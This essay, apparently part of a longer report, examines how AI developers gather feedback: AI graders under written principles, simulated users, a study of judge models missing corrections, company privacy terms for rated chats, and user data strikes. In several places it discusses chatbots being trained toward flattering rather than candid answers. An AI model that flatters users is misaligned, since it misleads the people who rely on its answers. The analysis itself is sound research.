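A language model can grade millions of answers without the boredom or nonresponse that affects human raters. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, the developer writes a list of principles. The model answers a question, criticizes its answer based on one of the principles, and writes a better version to train on. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Those choices train a reward model, as users' choices would.

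This makes developers less dependent on user ratings. If one principle is to be candid even when the truth is unwelcome, the grader can apply it in every conversation, however many users prefer flattery. The grader can also assess answers to people who never rate anything.

Influence shifts from users to the people who write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's summary of its own experiment, acknowledges that a small number of AI developers mainly decide a model's values and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the people who write it similar influence, since the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

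If a developer publishes its written principles, outsiders can see what it is aiming for, which they can't do with the preferences of 40 contractors. But a principle such as "be fair" leaves much to the grader's interpretation, which depends on its training, including any human ratings used in it. A grader may also repeat the same mistake millions of times, whereas human raters make different mistakes.

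**Simulated users.** A developer might also ask a language model to imitate particular users. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, based on their background and what they had written about themselves. Overall, it ranked the four versions of Llama much as the real people did. But when it held its own conversations in a participant's role, it identified that person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Reading the participant's real conversations raised this to 40%. The participants weren't perfectly consistent either, ranking their highest-rated version first 69% of the time.

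The simulated users also talked about different subjects from the real ones and were much more alike. A developer could use them to roughly estimate which version people prefer on average, but not to find out what an unusual minority wants. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better.

A grader may also miss errors that a user would notice, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, with good answers written by a strong model. They then had another model plant four kinds of error in each answer: swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name, and reversing a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. The model also wrote a complaint that a user might make about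 each error.

The researchers then had a larger and a smaller model revise the 2,000 flawed answers with and without the complaint. They did the same with 1,000 answers from real conversations in which users had complained. Finally, a judge model compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint:

| Revising model and type of answer | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the correct revision |
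|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a mistake. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the smaller model's results for planted errors as 49% and 81%.)

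The larger model's planted errors are the most informative case. When the larger model couldn't fix an error without help, the judge often failed to notice that the error was still there. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because models that struggle to correct a mistake also struggle to recognise the correction. Another of their tests supports this: the larger model judged correctly 88% of the time on errors it could fix by itself and 72% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

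The results for real conversations are much less certain. Another grader decided whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with a human check when the errors were planted (an agreement score of 0.81) but poorly for real conversations (0.24). The 34% figure is therefore weak evidence that judges overlook what real users want.

The paper's title also goes further than its evidence in calling user feedback a signal that language models cannot detect. The grader that decided whether a planted error had been fixed used the same model as the judge, but it saw the user's complaint and usually agreed with the human check. So the model could recognise many of the corrections when it was shown the complaint, and a developer might solve much of the problem by showing graders the complaint too. The researchers present as speculation the idea that feedback contains knowledge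 the model lacks. They tested revisions of answers and did not train any model on the feedback.

Their results also give a rough idea of how much more a written complaint helps than a thumbs-down. With no feedback, the larger model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors. Telling it only that there was a problem, which is about all a thumbs-down does, raised this to 89.7%. Identifying the problem raised it to 92.8%, and explaining how to fix the problem raised it to 95.6%. Real users may not gain as much by complaining, because these complaints came from the model that had planted the errors and had exact information about what was wrong.

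Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a fault in the recipe. A model classified only 48% of the complaints in the real conversations as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Training on the rest could teach an AI system to give everyone what only some users want, such as a vegan recipe.

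### The sources compared

Developers have more control over paid raters, panels and AI graders than over user ratings or Arena votes. This control protects them from an organised minority of users but makes the feedback depend more on their own choices.

| Source | Who takes part | Who selects them | What they judge | Influence on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | The few users who respond | The users themselves | Answers in their own conversations | One of several training signals; also used in A/B tests |
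| Paid raters | Contractors, from a few dozen upwards | The developer or a contractor firm | Answers chosen by the developer, under its instructions | Often large; more weight than hearts in Meta's experiment |
| Voting sites | Visitors who want to compare models | The visitors themselves | Two unnamed answers to their own question | Affects reputation and choice of version; some developers can train on the data |
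| Recruited panels | About 1,000 to 1,500 people in the cases above | Researchers or the developer, though people can decline | Answers to questions, or proposed rules | Mostly research and advice; OpenAI revised some of its rules |
| AI graders | A language model | The developer | Any answer, against written principles | Can affect every training example; the authors of the principles gain influence |

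## Whether a user should give or withhold feedback

A developer learns a good deal from a person who uses a chatbot all day without ever rating an answer, but nothing from a person who never uses one. Whether people should give feedback depends partly on what the developer would not learn without it.

### Three kinds of abstention

| | Ratings the developer gets | Conversations it may train on | Counted in usage figures |
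|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't use AI | None | None | No |
| People who use it but refuse data use | Only those they choose to give | Mostly just the ones they rate | Probably |
| People who use it without rating | None | All, where the terms allow it | Yes |

People who refuse to use AI give no feedback on it, and they include many of the people who distrust it most. They can't respond to an appeal to rate answers unless they start using the product they object to. Leaving a product also doesn't withdraw what a person has already contributed. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020), a review of how the public might use its data to influence technology companies, cites a study of people who left the dating app Grindr. Only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

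Chatbot users who opt out of training also withhold the corrections they type. Some opt out because they are private, and others, such as doctors and lawyers, because they discuss confidential matters. They probably still affect A/B tests, because the opt-out in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* covers training on what people write, and the company separately collects data on when and how they use its products. Even when users opt out, OpenAI may still use their sessions in Daybreak, a program for more sensitive work, to improve its models, according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

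Among users who withhold feedback, those who keep using a chatbot without rating it withhold the least, because the developer may still see their questions, their complaints and whether they come back. The developer misses opinions that don't show in behaviour, so a user who finds the chatbot too flattering but needs it for work will look content.

### What one response can change

One rating among millions almost never makes a difference for the person who gives it, which is the usual objection to giving feedback. The same is true of one vote in a national election. Defenders of voting reply that it can still be worthwhile because, in the very unlikely event that one vote changes the result, the change affects so many people.

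The same reasoning applies to ratings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer will release whichever of two versions wins more of a million side-by-side choices, and the worse version would waste one minute a year for each of 500 million users. If one version's share is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, one more choice has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing the outcome. Multiplying 500 million minutes by that chance gives 2,500 minutes, so a choice that takes a few seconds is worth about 42 hours of other people's time.

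That assumes the user picks the better version. If the user is right with probability *q*, the expected benefit is

(2*q* − 1) × 42 hours.

If the user has a 60% chance of choosing the better version, their feedback saves about 8 hours. If the chance is 40%, perhaps because the user tends to fall for flattery, it loses 8 hours. The calculation also assumes a close contest, because an extra choice changes nothing if one version is certain to win by 60 to 40.

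A single good report of a fault may be enough, unlike a single vote, so the danger is that everyone leaves it to someone else. If each of *n* people who notice a fault has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^*n*, or about 0.004% for a thousand people and 97% for three. Users can therefore reasonably assume that others will report a common error in English, but not an error in an answer about contracts in Lao.

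Ratings from rare users can also count for more. If a developer already has 10,000 ratings of English recipes, another one can move the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. If it has 20 ratings of Lao recipes, another can move the average by almost 5 points. Vincent and colleagues note that many researchers have found diminishing returns from adding data, across many kinds of system. But the Lao rating has this much influence only if the developer analyzes ratings of Lao recipes separately and doesn't discard subjects with so few raters.

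Expertise is hard to express with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose a pharmacist gives a thumbs-down to a clear, confident answer that contains a dangerous drug dose, and nine other people give it a thumbs-up. The pharmacist is outvoted, but if they also write down the correct dose, the developer can check who is right.

People acting together can change the mix of ratings. Suppose everyone uses a chatbot equally, and older people make up 10% of its users. If older people rate 0.2% of the answers they get and everyone else rates 1%, older people supply about 2% of the ratings. If they alone start rating 1%, they supply 10%. If everyone rates twice as often instead, older people still supply about 2%.

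A campaign for more feedback is most useful among under-represented users, and people who already rate often can ignore it. Users can only guess which group they belong to, because developers don't publish who gives ratings. A sensible guide is whether many other people would have noticed the same thing.

### Unpaid work and unequal power

Some people object that giving feedback is unpaid work for a company. Vincent and colleagues call liking, clicking, rating and posting "data labor". They draw on Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, who argue that people should receive some form of payment for their data, and on Posner and Weyl, who propose "data unions" to negotiate with technology companies for the people who supply it.

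Some kinds of feedback take more work than others. Cooper and Zafiroglu paid the survey respondents they recruited through Prolific the equivalent of £9 an hour. At that rate, a two-second click is worth half a penny and a written report that takes five minutes is worth 75p. Two such reports a week add up to about £78 of work a year.

Correcting an error helps other users as well as the company. A person who thinks the company should pay for feedback has a fair reason to stop writing long reports, but a click takes too little time to matter much. They may have a stronger complaint about the conversation that goes with the click, which could be worth far more to the company than two seconds of work.

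Another objection is that the developer decides what to do with the feedback, which is where the comparison with voting is weakest. Election officials count each vote once under published rules, and the result binds the loser. A developer can weight ratings however it likes, discard them or overrule them, and it rarely tells users what it has done. One argument for voting is that citizens owe each other a fair share of the effort in a system that treats them as equals. That argument is hard to extend to rating chatbots, because users can't know whether the developer treats their ratings equally.

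Still, developers do use some of this feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model. OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' feedback about false answers with other labelled data to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent things than GPT-3.5. In Meta's experiment with hearts, a very small share of messages also had a large effect, though users who sent a heart at the end of a chat surely weren't asking the model to say goodbye more often.

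Cooper and Zafiroglu worry that users will come to see rating answers as their natural role and stop looking for a larger one. Drawing on Sherry Arnstein's criticism of public participation in city planning, they want companies to work with groups and institutions that represent the people most affected by a model. They suggest workshops in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism, where people could discuss what a model is for as well as how it answers.

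This would help people who don't use chatbots, since a teacher doesn't need a ChatGPT account to have a view on ChatGPT in schools. But Cooper and Zafiroglu concede that such work needs steady funding and that its results are hard to turn into changes developers can make. Their survey also doesn't test whether clicking feedback buttons makes people less interested in having a larger say. A teacher could both attend a workshop and report an error in a worksheet.

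### The privacy cost

A user who sends a thumbs-up usually sends the conversation along with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve the right to train on rated conversations even when the user has otherwise refused. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes to the rules for Claude's consumer plans.

| | What the company gets with a rating | How long it keeps it | Training after an opt-out |
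|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | No fixed period for feedback | Yes, it may |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation, including uploaded content and style preferences | Up to five years | Yes, it may |
| Google, with the "Keep activity" setting off | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps | Up to three years, once reviewed | Yes, it may |

These terms change often, so their dates matter:

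- OpenAI's help page on data controls shows only how long ago it changed. A copy from 4 November 2026 has the label "Updated: 1 hour ago". The European privacy policy is dated 24 August 2026, and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* has a version dated 18 May 2026 with the same wording on retention.
- Anthropic's help page has no date. The latest privacy policy it lists took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic announced the five-year period for feedback with an earlier version, due on 28 September 2025, which it then postponed to 8 October. ThePrint confirms that the exception for feedback remains under the July 2026 policy.
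- Google's notice is dated 13 October 2026, and its accompanying answers to privacy questions are dated 26 October 2026.

Rating a response reduces privacy only a little for people who already allow training on their conversations. OpenAI may train on those conversations anyway, and Anthropic keeps them for five years whether or not they are rated. Ratings mainly affect the privacy of people who have opted out, because a single click can undo the opt-out for a whole conversation.

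The difference is largest at Google. When Keep activity is off and the user gives no feedback, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its models. If the user sends feedback, specially trained staff review it, and Google may keep the conversations for up to three years. The 24-hour window can also include unrelated chats, so someone who asks about a divorce in the morning and rates a recipe in the evening would send Google both chats.

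Google says it disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account, and Anthropic removes the user's ID before using feedback. The text may still identify people, because a conversation can include the names of the user's children or a letter from a friend who never agreed to its use. Deleting the chat later may not remove the data. Google keeps reviewed chats after a user deletes them, and OpenAI normally removes deleted data within 30 days, except for data it has already separated from the account for use in training.

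Employees have particular reason to be careful, because Anthropic may train on business customers' rated conversations. A lawyer who clicks thumbs-up could give Anthropic a client's documents to train on. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can protect clients by switching off the rating buttons for everyone in the organisation, but Anthropic then gets no ratings from any of those employees.

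A user who wants to report a fault without sharing private details can try to reproduce it in a new chat with invented names and numbers, then rate that answer. This doesn't always work, since the chatbot may answer correctly the second time. OpenAI and Anthropic collect the conversation linked to the rating, so the original chat is not shared. On Gemini with Keep activity off, the user would have to wait until the private chat was more than 24 hours old before rating the new one.

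### Withholding data to gain bargaining power

Users could threaten to give less feedback instead of giving more. Vincent and colleagues define data leverage as the power people have because technology depends on data they generate. A group exerts it by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. In a data strike, people stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. They might demand, for example, better privacy or a share of the profits.

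Some people seem willing to do this. In one survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30% of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of a technology in protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so. But the same review reports that people find it hard to give up products that are useful to them, and some former users speak of "relapsing". Opting out of training is easier to sustain, because people can keep using the chatbot.

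Deleting past data can hurt a company more than withholding new data, but only if the company also has to remove what its models learned from that data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. Without that kind of enforcement, a user's old ratings could keep influencing a model after the user deleted them.

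Most users already don't rate anything, so if a million of them went on a ratings strike, the developer would lose no ratings. The users with bargaining power are those who now supply a lot of ratings, or ratings that are hard to replace. Vincent and colleagues make a similar point about "power users", whose data can matter more than other people's, and about targeted strikes that reduce a system's performance on a single subject.

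Even a large strike may do little harm if it is spread evenly. If a random half of the people behind a million ratings stop, the usual margin of error rises only from 0.10 to 0.14 percentage points. A strike by most of the physicians who rate medical answers could do much more harm if the developer can't replace them with other physicians or an AI grader.

A strike can also backfire. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 ratings that compare a flattering chatbot with a candid one, 40,000 from users who prefer candour and 60,000 from users who prefer flattery. If the users who prefer candour withhold their ratings to protest against flattery, the margin of error grows by about 29%, but support for the flattering version rises from 60% to 100%.

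A data strike therefore makes more sense when its demand concerns pay, privacy or the company's conduct. The strikers lose some influence over the model's answers while it lasts, but they may find that acceptable. If their demand is to change the answers, the strike gives people who keep responding more say over those answers. Either way, the strikers have to announce their demand, because a developer can't distinguish a silent protest from ordinary lack of interest.

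People can avoid some of this difficulty by giving their data to a competitor, which is also a form of leverage under Vincent and colleagues' definition. Translators who object to one company's terms could give their corrections to a rival with better terms, so that their knowledge still influences a model. Deliberately giving false ratings is another form of leverage, but it harms other users, who may share the protesters' objections without knowing about the protest.

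### What makes a report useful

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked people who had written comments in ChatGPT which kinds of feedback they thought most useful. They most often named technical problems, including incorrect information, and the speed and quality of answers. They named social and ethical concerns less often. The survey didn't measure which feedback helped OpenAI. The experiment described earlier provides better evidence of what helps, because the model in it fixed more errors when the feedback was more detailed.

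The comment "Bad answer" could mean that a summary is false, rude or too long. A developer who reads "The contract has no clause 14, and the notice period in clause 9 is 60 days, not 30" knows exactly what to check. If the chatbot also offers a list of complaints, it's worth choosing the closest one, because the BlenderBot 3 team trained on multiple-choice answers but left out the free text.

Giving a reason also helps a developer tell a fault from a personal preference. A user who writes "This recipe contains chicken, and I had asked for a vegan one" is reporting that the system didn't follow instructions, while one who writes "I'd rather have a vegan recipe" is only stating a preference.

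It's better to check an answer before rating it, because ChatGPT users couldn't change a rating once they had sent it, at least when Cooper and Zafiroglu examined the buttons. Users who can't tell whether an answer is true do no harm by leaving it unrated, but giving a thumbs-up to an answer because it sounds confident could help teach the model to sound confident.

Correct answers deserve good ratings even when they are unwelcome. Suppose a user asks about a plan to open a café, and the chatbot correctly points out that the rent alone would exceed the expected income. If the reward model predicts a 30% chance of approval for this answer, a thumbs-up produces a penalty of −log 0.3, or about 1.2. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer with a predicted 90% chance produces a penalty of about 0.1. Approving the bad news therefore leads to a much larger correction to the reward model, and a comment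 such as "you're right, I had left out the rent" would let a person reading it see why the user approved.
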